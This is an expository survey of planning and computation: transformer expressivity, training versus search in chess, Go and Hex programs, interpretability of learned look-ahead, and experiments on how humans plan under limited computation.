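A neural network with fixed weights multiplies, adds and compares numbers of limited precision, and a Boolean circuit can do the same with a modest number of gates per operation. A network of polynomial size can therefore be written as a circuit of polynomial size, with the weights serving as the advice string. For example, a network with a trillion 16-bit weights has 16 trillion bits of advice.

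Training determines the values of those bits. The theorems cover all possible values, including any that no training method could find, so more data or a better learning algorithm doesn't help. Running the network a polynomial number of times before each action doesn't help either, because the whole computation still fits in a polynomial-size circuit.

The theorems don't give the problem size at which a particular network starts to fail, and a network may be large enough for every problem its owner will ever use it on.

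### What a transformer can compute in one pass

The networks behind large language models are more limited when they answer immediately. A transformer processes its input in a fixed number of layers, and in each layer every position can gather information from other positions. A longer input therefore adds parallel computation but no sequential steps.

According to Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), one pass through a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰ if the precision of its numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input length. TC⁰ is the class of problems solvable by polynomial-size circuits of constant depth, whose gates can take any number of inputs and include majority gates, which output 1 when most of their inputs are 1. TC⁰ is contained in P, and whether the two are equal was still an open question in August 2026.

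A transformer can do more if it writes intermediate steps (a chain of thought) before it answers. Each new token becomes part of the input to the next pass, so the number of sequential passes grows with the length of the chain. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much a transformer gains from chains of different lengths. The table combines their results with later ones from the survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta.

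| Intermediate steps for input length $n$ | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About $\log n$ | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About $n$ | Any problem a finite automaton can solve, and some others, but nothing that needs much more than $n^2$ time |
| Polynomial in $n$ | Exactly the problems in P |
| Unlimited | Anything a computer can solve |

The positive results in the table show that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them. Merrill and Sabharwal prove theirs for a slightly idealized transformer, in which each attention head averages equally over the positions with the highest score.

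The threshold problem for MDPs, where the agent sees the full state, is P-complete, so if TC⁰ ≠ P, no fixed-depth transformer can solve every MDP in one pass. A transformer given polynomially many steps could carry out backward induction. For POMDPs, where the agent sees only part of the state, even that many steps are not enough unless P = PSPACE. Merrill and Sabharwal caution that running a large transformer for polynomially many steps is likely to be impractical.

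One pass may not be enough to keep track of the state. Suppose an agent knows the order of five cards and then hears a long series of shuffles, each of which rearranges the cards in one of 60 permitted ways. The agent can easily work out the final order one shuffle at a time, but no TC⁰ computation can find it for series of every length unless TC⁰ equals NC¹, a class that contains TC⁰.

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan et al., 2026) extends this from the worst case to the average. As a series of random shuffles of this kind gets longer, the best accuracy possible with any fixed number of passes approaches 1/60, the same as guessing. In the paper's experiments, small transformers that wrote down the running result were correct at every length tested, up to 128 shuffles, but their accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters erased that result.

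*Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) describes transformers that can replace written intermediate steps with repeated passes through the same layers. An agent that uses one still has to run the extra passes when it makes a decision.

### When computing in advance pays

Suppose that training a policy costs $F$, that each decision then costs $c_p$, and that explicit search would cost $c_s$ per decision. Training pays for itself after

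$$N^*=\frac{F}{c_s-c_p}$$

decisions. As an illustration, let training cost \$200,000, a search 5 cents and a run of the trained network 0.1 cents. Each decision saves 4.9 cents, so the break-even point is about 4.1 million decisions. A fleet of 1,000 robots that each make one decision per second would reach it in 68 minutes, while a single agent making one decision per minute would take almost eight years.

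The formula holds only if the two methods choose equally well. If the network's choices are worth 2 cents less on average, the net saving falls to 2.9 cents and the break-even point rises to 6.9 million decisions. If the difference is more than 4.9 cents, training never recovers its cost. The agent must also reach the break-even point before its environment changes enough to require retraining.

Exact policies are still practical to store for small problems. In an MDP with 20 on-off variables and two actions, a table of the best action in each state takes up 131 kilobytes. With 50 variables it takes up about 141 terabytes, so storing an exact policy for larger problems requires some structure that shortens it. Independent bandits have such structure, since one Gittins index for each state of each arm is enough to specify the policy.

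In other worlds, an agent can store good responses to common situations and search in unusual ones. Suppose it can recognize the cases its network handles well, and these make up 90% of its decisions. If it runs the network every time and also searches in the remaining 10%, its average cost per decision is 0.6 cents, and the savings cover the cost of training after about 4.5 million decisions.

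## Trained networks compared with explicit search

Training a policy in advance is worthwhile only if the policy chooses about as well as the search it replaces. This is easy to measure in board games, where researchers can run the same program with and without search. Networks that choose moves without search can now play chess at grandmaster level, but every program tested both ways was much stronger with search.

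Most of these experiments use chess and Go. Both players see the whole board, so these games are not POMDPs, but they have far too many positions for anyone to compute perfect play.

### How training distils search into a network

Google DeepMind (2017) announced AlphaGo Zero as a Go program that learned only by playing against itself, starting from random moves. For each position, its network outputs a probability $p_a$ for every move $a$ and an estimate $v$ of the final result, between −1 for a loss and 1 for a win. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe the training cycle:

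1. Run 1,600 simulated lines of play from the current position. Each simulation follows the moves with the highest sum of two numbers: the average evaluation so far, and a bonus for moves that the network favours but the search has rarely tried. When it reaches a new position, the network evaluates that position, and the result updates the averages along the line.
2. Convert the number of visits to each move into probabilities $\pi_a$, and use them to pick the move to play.
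3. At the end of the game, record the result $z$, which is 1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.
4. Adjust the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce the loss
$$(z-v)^2-\sum_a\pi_a\log p_a+c\,\|\theta\|^2,$$
where the last term discourages large weights.
5. Play more games with the improved network.

Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the search visits them 200, 1,200 and 200 times. The training target is the share of visits each move received: 12.5%, 75% and 12.5%. The middle term of the loss is 1.19 before training and falls to its minimum, 0.74, if the network learns to match the target. The network will then favour the second move before any search, and the next search can start from this better guess.

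Silver and colleagues used Elo ratings to compare the final network with the full program. A player rated $D$ points above its opponent has an expected score of $1/(1+10^{-D/400})$ per game, or about 75% for a 200-point lead. The network alone was rated 3,055, and the full program, with five seconds of search per move, was rated 5,185. Taken literally, this difference means that the network alone would win about one game in 210,000 against the full program. The network alone was still almost as strong as the version of AlphaGo that used search to beat the European champion in 2015, which was rated 3,144.

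### Chess without search

AlphaGo Zero's network learned from searches that the network itself guided. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) instead trained a transformer to imitate a separate program, the chess engine Stockfish 16. They had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in positions from 10 million online games. The resulting 15.3 billion evaluations would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years.

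The largest transformer, with 270 million parameters, learned to predict Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning after a given move. To play, it evaluates each legal move and picks the one with the highest predicted chance of winning. Memorization can't explain its results on chess puzzles, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data. The table compares it with other players that Ruoss and colleagues tested.

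| Player | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved | Milliseconds per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 270 million parameters | 2,299 | 95.4% | 57 |
| AlphaZero, move probabilities only | 1,777 | 56.1% | 5 |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | 2,470 | 95.6% | 293 |
| Leela, move probabilities only | 2,292 | 88.6% | 4 |
| Leela, position values only | 2,418 | 95.9% | 117 |
| Leela, 400 simulations | 2,858 | 99.6% | 116 |
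| Stockfish, 50 ms per legal move (the teacher) | 2,711 | 99.8% | 1,525 |

AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero use the same kind of training as AlphaGo Zero. Using search instead of playing the network's most probable move raised AlphaZero's rating by 693 points and Leela's by 566. The transformer's rating implies that it would score about 9% against its teacher, though it chose moves about 27 times as fast.

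The transformer reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 against human opponents online, but only 2,299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that humans often resign lost positions where a program would play on, that programs punish occasional tactical mistakes more severely, and that ratings from the two groups of opponents may not be comparable.

Two of the transformer's weaknesses come from what it can't represent. Chess is a draw if the same position occurs three times, but the transformer takes only the current board as input, so it can't detect when a repetition is coming. It also treats nearly all winning moves alike, because it sorts values into 128 bins and every forced checkmate falls into the top one. In one game, a smaller version of the transformer chose a checkmate in five moves over one in three. A player like this may switch between winning plans without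 completing any. Ruoss and colleagues therefore let Stockfish choose among the top five moves when all of them seemed certain to win, so the player they tested occasionally relied on search.

Larger networks played better, but the gains shrank. Going from 9 million to 136 million parameters added 234 points, and doubling the size from there added only 40. Ruoss and colleagues could not tell whether further scaling would close the gap with Stockfish.

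Specialized networks have since done better. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by Monroe and the Leela team, describes one that recognizes fortresses, which are defensive positions that a stronger opponent cannot break. In one example, it finds the only move that saves the game. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that such networks outperform theirs at a similar size with less computation. But the strongest engines still search. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes Stockfish 17, the strongest engine at the time, as a classical search program that uses a neural network to help evaluate positions.

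### The exchange rate between training and search

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much search a better-trained network can replace. The experiments used Hex, in which two players take turns placing tokens to try to connect opposite sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, then varied the size of the search during play from 1 to 512 positions.

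On the 9×9 board, ten times as much training computation replaced about fifteen times as much search. For a fixed playing strength, this means

$$C_{\text{search}}\propto C_{\text{train}}^{-1.18}.$$

For example, if a program must examine 450 positions per move to reach a certain strength, it needs to examine about 30 with a network that has had ten times the training, and about 2 with one that has had a hundred times the training. More training can't reduce the search below one position, at which point the program plays the network's choice.

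Jones had thought of computation during play as much less demanding than computation during training, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. Jones suggests the key difference is that a search has to improve the choice in only one position, while training has to improve choices across all the positions the network may meet.

Each row and column added to the Hex board multiplied the training computation needed for perfect play by about seven. If this trend continued, a 19×19 board would need about 280 million times as much computation as a 9×9 board. This fits the theory, since finding the winner from an arbitrary Hex position is PSPACE-complete when the board can be any size.

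The benefit of training also depends on the game. In Jones's data, ten times as much computation multiplies the odds of winning by about 20. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) reports significantly smaller gains from training in Connect Four and Pentago.

Developers of language models face a similar choice between using computation for training and using it to answer each question. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a deep learning textbook, describes training computation as roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. A developer can instead use more computation on each question by having the model reason longer, generate several answers, search through partial solutions or check its work. According to the textbook, scaling laws are measurements on a particular family of models,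 so the ratio from Hex can't be assumed to apply to language models.

The value of generating extra answers depends on whether the model can recognize a good one. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of being correct, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 60 attempts is correct. Extra attempts are therefore very useful for a mathematical proof that a computer can check, but much less useful for a question with no reliable check.

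Training can also distil a search through possible chains of thought. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) compares a reasoning model to a policy that guides such a search. Rewarding chains that reach a verifiably correct answer makes the model more likely to produce similar chains, much as AlphaGo Zero's network learns to favour the moves its search visited most.

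### Look-ahead inside a chess network

A network that plays without an external search might still consider future moves internally. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) looks for this in Leela's network, a transformer with 15 layers that stores a separate set of activations for each square of the board. It uses 22,500 puzzles, selected because Leela's network solved them and a weaker network did not.

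Each puzzle has a best line of play, in which the player and the opponent alternate moves. Jenner and colleagues focused on the third move in this line, which is the player's second. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to a square where a pawn captures it, then delivers checkmate with a rook. A network that looks ahead should use information about the square the rook will move to when it chooses the knight move.

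To find out whether it does, they made a small change to each position that strongly affected Leela's choice of move but barely affected the weaker network's. They then copied the activations for one square from the altered position into Leela's calculation for the original position, and measured the change in the log odds of the correct move, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. A reduction of 1.5 in the log odds lowers a move's probability from 50% to 18%.

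| Test | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Copy activations for the third move's destination in layer 10 | Log odds fall by 1.88 on average | The most important of 61 other squares: 0.55 |
| Remove one attention link from the third move's destination to the first move's | Log odds fall by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles | Removing the same attention head's other 4,095 links has a much smaller effect |
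| Block information about the consequences of the third move | Log odds fall by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles | Blocking links for other types of piece, or from a random square, has little effect |
| Train a simple probe to read the third move's destination from the activations | 92% accuracy | The same probe on an untrained network: 15% |

The comparisons rule out some simpler explanations. If the interventions had only damaged the network in a general way, intervening on other squares and links should have had about as much effect. If the probe were computing the future move by itself, it should also have succeeded on the untrained network. Recognizing familiar patterns on the current board is also an unlikely explanation, because the alterations hardly affected the weaker network.

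These tests follow a single line of play, in positions chosen because they probably require look-ahead. They don't show that the network compares several lines or that it looks ahead in ordinary positions. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. The seventh seems to be near the limit, since a probe identified it only slightly better than a probe of an untrained network did. The paper also tested 609 puzzles with two good lines. Disrupting the squares used in one line often made the network choose the other, which suggests that it had represented both. The strength of the effects varied greatly with the type of position.

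In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) found further evidence of parallel computation in a newer Leela network. They broke its calculations into simpler components and traced which ones affected each candidate move. Different moves depended on largely separate pathways.

### Plans inside a Sokoban network

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push may make a level unsolvable. Nothing is hidden or random, but deciding whether a level has a solution is PSPACE-complete when levels can be any size.

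Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a network for this game in 2019. It has three layers that run three times before each move and keep their activations from one move to the next. It was trained without search or an explicit model of the game, yet giving it six extra steps of computation before it moves raises its success rate at solving levels by 4.7%.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) describes probes trained to read the network's planned route from its activations. For each square, the probes predict which way the agent will next enter it and which way it will next push a box off it. The predictions became more accurate as the network was given more time to compute, so the plan seemed to improve before the agent moved.

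Bush and colleagues tested whether the network uses this plan by changing it. They built levels with a short route and a long one, then added the probes' vectors to the network's activations to make the activations represent the long route. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route.

| Layer changed | Agent's route: probe vectors | Agent's route: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
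|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

If the represented route were only a by-product of a decision made elsewhere in the network, changing that representation should not redirect the agent. Disturbing the network by a similar amount with random vectors usually did not redirect the agent, although the success rates of these vectors varied widely between trials.

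*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) used harder levels and found that a probe could predict box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. The agent sometimes walks in circles before making an irreversible move. Its plan changes 60% faster during these circles than at other times, which suggests that it has learned to delay when it needs more time to compute.

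A year later, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, identified much of the mechanism. Of the 96 channels in the network's memory, 59 represent routes. For example, one might be active on the squares where a box should move right. Erasing what these 59 channels carry over from the previous step reduced the success rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the route channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

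The network builds routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, one square at a time. When a route meets an obstacle, negative activations spread back along it and erase its last few steps, so that another route can replace it. Where routes conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. Making the connections that extend routes 1.4 times as strong let the agent solve a 40×40 level, although it had trained only on 10×10 boards.

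### Where search begins

Researchers disagree about whether this counts as search. Bush and colleagues say it strongly resembles a search that works from both ends in parallel. In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues define search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the best. They found no sign that the network assigns a value to each plan, and concluded with low confidence that it doesn't search. The mechanism described in 2025 falls in between, since partial routes compete and dead ends disappear, but none of the components the researchers identified scores a complete plan.

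The line between a trained network and explicit search is also unclear for chess programs. When Leela's search is limited to one position, it plays the network's first choice. The version that uses only position values has no search tree, but it evaluates the position after every legal move. The transformer trained by Ruoss and colleagues also evaluates every legal move before choosing.

It is more useful to compare trained networks and explicit search by how much they compute per decision and whether they can compute more when a position is difficult. A network with a fixed number of layers can look ahead only so far, while an external search can continue for as long as there is time. The Sokoban network falls between the two because it can compute for longer, but only by using up moves in the game.

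### Positions that networks misjudge

A network may find a move through internal look-ahead and then play a different one. Sandmann and colleagues applied Leela's output layer to the activations at earlier layers to see what the network would play without the later layers. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer favoured the correct move but the final layer did not. The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of these puzzles, and the network usually played a quieter move instead.

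The tests that Jenner and colleagues used gave similar results on these puzzles, so a failure of look-ahead doesn't explain the mistakes. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the later layers favour safe moves too strongly. When they changed the activations to put less weight on the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles. With the same change, it solved 519 more puzzles in a general set of 10,000 but failed 129 that it had previously solved. The preference for safe moves therefore seems to be generally useful but to cause mistakes in unusual positions.

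Lin and colleagues found a more striking example in the newer network, which assigned a probability of only 28.8% to a move that delivers immediate checkmate and 35.8% to a pawn capture.

Search can correct this kind of mistake. In 97.0% of the puzzles that Sandmann and colleagues collected, Leela's estimate of the position was higher after the correct move than after the move it chose. The search used in training would also have put 93.1% of its visits on the correct move, on average. With enough search, the full program finds these solutions, but it takes longer because the network initially gives the correct move a low probability.

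Search helps less when the network misjudges the positions the search reaches. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) demonstrated this with an opponent trained specifically to beat KataGo, a strong open-source Go program. The opponent lures KataGo into forming a ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. The attack worked even when KataGo examined up to 10 million positions per move. One of the researchers learned the method and, without computer help, used it to beat several superhuman programs.

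More search probably didn't solve the problem because of how these programs evaluate moves. In AlphaGo Zero's method, the value of a move is the average of the network's evaluations of the positions that follow. If the network wrongly evaluates the ring as safe in nearly all of those positions, averaging more of them preserves the error. To correct it, the search has to look far enough ahead to reach positions where the network's evaluations reflect the danger.

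KataGo's developer added positions from such attacks to its training data. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a new version of the attack won 65% of games against the retrained program when the program examined 4,096 positions per move. After further retraining, another version won 56% of games even when KataGo examined 65,536. The attacks were less effective than they had been against the original program, but neither retraining nor search had removed the weakness.

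Ordinary tests can miss such failures, because a rating only measures results against particular opponents from particular starting positions. If a program solved all 10,000 puzzles in a random sample, we could be 95% confident that it would fail on fewer than 0.03% of similar puzzles. We could infer little from this about how it would handle positions that an opponent had sought out.

Small Hex boards allow a stricter test because the program MoHex can play perfectly on boards up to 9×9. Jones's best networks, using a search of 64 positions, did about as well as MoHex over 128 games on each board size. This doesn't prove that the networks play perfectly, because the games covered only a small fraction of possible positions. Perfect play on a 9×9 board also wouldn't contradict the hardness theorems, which concern how the required computation grows with problem size.

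## How people plan when exact planning is out of reach

People also have to divide their effort between learning good responses in advance and thinking ahead when a choice comes up, and they think ahead slowly. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) describes brain recordings in which people simulate the future at roughly 800 milliseconds per state. At that rate, considering all 12,093,235 histories in ten steps of the tiger problem would take 112 days. The recordings also show faster sequences, at 40 to 200 milliseconds per step. Even at 40 milliseconds per step, the task would take more than five days, and nobody knows whether these faster sequences play the same role in planning.

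People must therefore ignore most possible futures, and psychologists have tried to find out which ones they ignore. Their experiments mostly use tasks with known rules and no random events, so they show how people cope with many possible plans. They show much less about how people plan when the state is hidden.

### The best use of limited thought

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, propose that researchers model the mind as making the best use of limited computation. Out of the set $\mathcal H$ of mental procedures that a human brain can carry out, the best is

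$$h^*=\arg\max_{h\in\mathcal H}\Big(\mathbb E[u(\text{result})\mid h]-\mathbb E[\text{cost}\mid h]\Big).$$

The cost is whatever the person could have gained by using the same time and mental resources for something else. If this cost were zero and $\mathcal H$ contained every possible procedure, the problem would be ordinary expected-utility maximization.

Suppose someone repeatedly guesses which of two lamps will light up next. The left lamp lights up 70% of the time, but the person can decide only by imagining single trials and choosing the lamp that lights up more often in them. Each guess takes ten seconds, plus one second for every imagined trial.

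| Imagined trials per guess | Correct guesses | Correct guesses per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 3.00 |
| 1 | 58% | 3.16 |
| 3 | 61% | 2.83 |
| 5 | 63% | 2.54 |

More thought always improves the guess here, but after one imagined trial the improvement is worth less than the time it takes. A person who imagines one trial will choose the left lamp 70% of the time. People and other animals often choose options about as frequently as those options pay off, and Lieder and Griffiths cite this kind of calculation as a possible explanation.

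To apply the formula, a researcher describes the problem people face, assumes a set of mental operations and how much time and effort each takes, works out the best procedure, and compares it with what people do. If the predictions fail, the researcher revises the assumptions. The main testable prediction is that people will plan differently when the environment rewards a different way of planning.

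### Which futures people examine

After each thought, a planner has to decide whether to keep thinking and what to think about next. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe models that treat these decisions as a separate MDP whose actions are mental operations. Researchers can't observe thoughts directly, so some experiments hide the rewards and make people click to reveal them.

In one such task, 95 people moved a cartoon spider three steps through a web. Each spot held −10, −5, 5 or 10 points with equal probability. Clicking a spot revealed its points but caused a three-second delay. People could click only spots next to the start or to a spot they had already revealed.

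Before any clicks, every route is worth 0 on average. After one click, the person can take the revealed reward if it is positive and take another route if it is negative, for an average of (5 + 10)/4 = 3.75 points. Someone who would give up more than 3.75 points to avoid the delay from clicking should therefore not click.

Suppose the first click reveals a 10. Clicking the next spot along that route can't improve the choice by itself, because even a −10 there would leave the route no worse on average than an unexplored one. But it lets the person click one of the two final spots, and that second click is again worth 3.75 points. The two clicks together are worthwhile if each costs less than about 1.9 points, but a planner that valued every click as if it were the last would stop before making them.

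The best strategy in this web usually explores the most promising route found so far. People did this on 81.5% of their clicks, compared with 51.7% for random clicking. They earned 4.94 points more per trial than they would have by clicking at random, and 0.92 points less than was possible with the same number of clicks. The resource-rational model gave the best predictions for 45 people, a simple rule of exploring the most promising route for 41, and other models for 9.

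A follow-up with 298 people varied where the large rewards and penalties were. When these were all at the first step of each route, the best strategy was to check the first steps of several routes. When they were at the last step, it was better to follow one route to its end. People changed their strategy to suit each layout, so no single fixed rule explains their behaviour.

When another 291 people could click on spots in any order, those whose largest rewards were at the end usually started there. But when rewards were equally large everywhere, people explored forwards from the start more than the model predicted, though they lost little by doing so. They clicked on a spot after revealing the one before it 92.4% of the time, compared with 75.5% under the best strategy.

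Evidence from ordinary chess is similar. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe an analysis that used the chess engine Stockfish to estimate how much a deeper search would improve the choice of move in more than 12 million online games. Players spent longer on positions where deeper search was more useful, and this tendency was stronger among better players.

### Stopping at a large loss

Other evidence suggests that people sometimes use a shortcut even when it costs them money. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head* (Huys, Eshel and colleagues, 2012), 46 people moved between six boxes by pressing one of two buttons. Each move gained or lost a known number of points, and people planned sequences of two to eight moves. The largest gain was always 140 points, while the largest loss was 70, 100 or 140 points, depending on the group.

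One three-move route began with the large loss, followed by a gain of 140 and a loss of 20. The best alternative lost 20 points in total. In the group with losses of 140, the two routes were equally good, so a person could ignore every move after the large loss and still do as well as possible. In the group with losses of 70, the route that began with the loss earned 50 points in total.

Huys and colleagues modelled pruning as a probability $g$ that a person stops evaluating a route on reaching a large loss and counts the rest as zero. If the person evaluates everything else fully, the route is worth

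$$-70+(1-g)(140-20)$$

to them. This is less than −20 if $g$ is above 0.58, so a person who prunes more often than that will miss the better route.

A model in which people looked ahead to the end of every sequence predicted 77% of their choices. The best model, which included pruning and an attraction to boxes that had been rewarding, predicted 91%. For 40 of the 46 people, the estimated probability of stopping the search ahead was higher after a large loss than elsewhere. People also weighted losses about 1.4 times as heavily as gains, but this did not account for the pruning.

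Pruning was about as common in the groups where it reduced earnings as in the group where it was harmless. Huys and colleagues conclude that pruning is a reflex triggered by large losses, regardless of the consequences. This is evidence against the idea that people tailor every shortcut to the task, though the effort the reflex saves over a lifetime of decisions might still outweigh the harm it does.

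### Leaving things off the map

A planner can also save effort by simplifying the problem before searching. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, tested this with mazes that people could see in full. Their model assumes that a person picks a subset $c$ of the obstacles, plans the best route $\pi_c$ as if the others did not exist, and then follows it in the real maze. The value of the simplified map is

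$$\mathrm{VOR}(c)=U(\pi_c)-|c|,$$

where $U(\pi_c)$ is the utility of the route in the real maze and $|c|$ is the number of obstacles on the map. Each step through the maze costs 1. If overlooking an obstacle would add three steps, the person should include it, but an obstacle that makes no difference to the route should be left out.

In the first experiment, 161 people each solved 12 mazes with seven obstacles and then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. They reported being more aware of the obstacles that the model included. Another 78 people solved mazes in which some important obstacles were far from the best route. Afterwards, they saw two possible positions for an obstacle and had to say which was real. The model predicted their accuracy and confidence.

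People might have remembered these obstacles only because they had looked at them or moved past them. To test this, Ho and colleagues showed the same layouts to 88 people who did not have to plan, and had another 80 follow a trail of markers along routes that earlier participants had taken. The model still helped predict the original group's answers after accounting for what these two groups remembered. It also improved predictions based on a combination of ten alternatives, including distance from the route and several kinds of search.

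These experiments used small grids. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) applies the same approach to driving, where an overtaking driver has to track the cars in the next lane as well as the car ahead.

### Depth and experience

*Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) studies how planning changes with practice, using a version of tic-tac-toe on a 4×9 board where the first player to get four pieces in a row wins. The game has about $1.2\times10^{16}$ positions in which play can continue. The paper's model scores a position by counting patterns such as three in a row, explores the most promising line of play and prunes moves that look bad. It also leaves out some patterns at random to imitate lapses of attention.

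The model correctly predicted 40.8% of the moves that 40 people made in games it had not been fitted to. Its predictions also correlated with how long these people thought and, in a separate experiment, with where ten players looked.

Thirty other people played five sessions and gained 90 Elo points on average, enough to score about 63% against an opponent of their original strength. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of these points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights. The players' judgement of positions did not improve. With practice, 1,000 users of a mobile app also planned more deeply and made fewer oversights, but their judgement, which was poorer to begin with, improved too.

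When 30 people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move, they played no better with more time, even though they planned further ahead according to the model's estimates. By the same estimates, they also overlooked more patterns when they had 20 seconds, which may have cancelled out the benefit of planning further ahead.

The model fits people best with a planning depth of four to six moves, which is more than players report. One reason is that it stops searching at random, so it often continues after its choice has settled. Estimates from different tasks are also hard to compare because, as *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (2025) notes, planning depth has no single definition. In that paper's task, people collect gems on a grid without crossing the same point twice, and depth is the number of gems they plan to collect, from one to eight.

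Beginners seem to do much less. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, studied more than 1,000 people and 121 board games, almost all of them new to the participants. One group of 238 read the rules and estimated the first player's chances before anyone had played. The table shows how much of the variation in their average estimates each model explained.

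| Model of how people evaluate a new game | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Imagine random moves | 47% |
| Look one move ahead in a few imagined games | 81% |
| Look about five moves ahead, with better evaluation of positions | 65% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 60% |

Because people's answers varied randomly, no model could be expected to explain much more than 82% of the variation. The best model simulates about six games and chooses each move by whether it helps the player win or blocks the opponent. It examines about 1/500 as many positions as the model that looks five moves ahead. When Collins and colleagues changed the best model's features one at a time, deeper search made the fit worse. The best model also predicted how people played their first games.

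### Knapsack problems and measures of difficulty

If limited computation shapes human choices, people should do worse on problems that need more computation. *Uncertainty and computational complexity* (2018) points out that this isn't obvious, because nobody has a formal description of how the brain computes. A problem that is hard for one algorithm might be easy for the procedure people use.

In *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, Murawski and Bossaerts (2016) tested 20 people on the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. The aim is to choose the most valuable set of items that stays within a weight limit. Participants had two attempts at each of eight versions, with up to four minutes per attempt. They found the best set in 37.4% of attempts, but their sets averaged 97.4% of the maximum value. Filling the knapsack at random would have achieved 85.3%.

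The success rate ranged from 2.7% on the hardest version to 74.4% on the easiest. It fell as the number of items rose and as a measure called Sahni-$k$ rose. Sahni-$k$ is the smallest number of items that someone must choose correctly by trial and error before the greedy method can complete the best set. The greedy method adds items in order of value per unit of weight.

For example, suppose the weight limit is 10. Item A weighs 6 and is worth 12, while B and C each weigh 5 and are worth 9. The greedy method takes A first and then has no room for anything else, so it gets 12. If the person starts with B, the greedy method adds C and gets 18, so $k=1$.

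Participants tended to begin with the greedy choices, so it makes sense that Sahni-$k$ predicted their failures. The size of the table that dynamic programming would need did not predict the failures. Murawski and Bossaerts had expected this, because the table would need far more working memory than people have. *Not so smart?* (2023) used the same eight versions and also found that performance fell as Sahni-$k$ rose, although its participants solved 50.3% of those versions.

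Other measures of difficulty don't depend on a particular algorithm. A knapsack question that asks whether any set of items can reach a target value is usually easy when the target is very low or very high, and hardest in between, where either answer is plausible. *The neural dynamics associated with computational complexity* (2024) uses a measure of this kind to study 20 people, who answered 78% of such questions correctly. *Task-independent metrics of computational hardness predict human cognitive performance* (2022) compares knapsack questions with 3-SAT and with finding a short route through a set of cities. Difficulty, as assessed by its general measures, affected performance similarly on all three.

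These results concern the difficulty of individual problem instances, most of them small enough for a computer to solve immediately, so they don't show that human performance depends on whether a problem is NP-complete or PSPACE-complete.

The knapsack results also conflict with a simple version of resource rationality, under which people should stop searching when further effort isn't worthwhile. On average, most of the participants' search time brought no improvement. They may have continued because they couldn't tell they had already found the best set. Participants achieved the highest relative values on the hardest versions, so they lost little value when they failed to find the best set.

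### Is the best shortcut any easier to find?

Resource-rational analysis replaces one optimization problem with another, which may be just as hard. Iris van Rooij, Patricia Rich and colleagues have raised this kind of objection to theories of cognition. Lieder and Griffiths cite van Rooij to argue that the problems earlier rational theories assign to people are often intractable, but the same concern applies to their own formula.

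Suppose that for every plan there is a mental procedure that carries it out, and that all these procedures take the same effort. The best procedure is then the one that carries out the best plan, so finding it is at least as hard as finding the plan. Allowing only short procedures doesn't remove the difficulty, since Mundhenk showed that finding the best short program for a finite-horizon POMDP is NP^PP-complete.

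Ho and colleagues' calculations run into this problem. With seven obstacles, there are 128 possible simplified maps, and they solved the maze for every one. With 30 obstacles, there would be more than a billion maps. A person who did this before planning would save no effort by simplifying the map.

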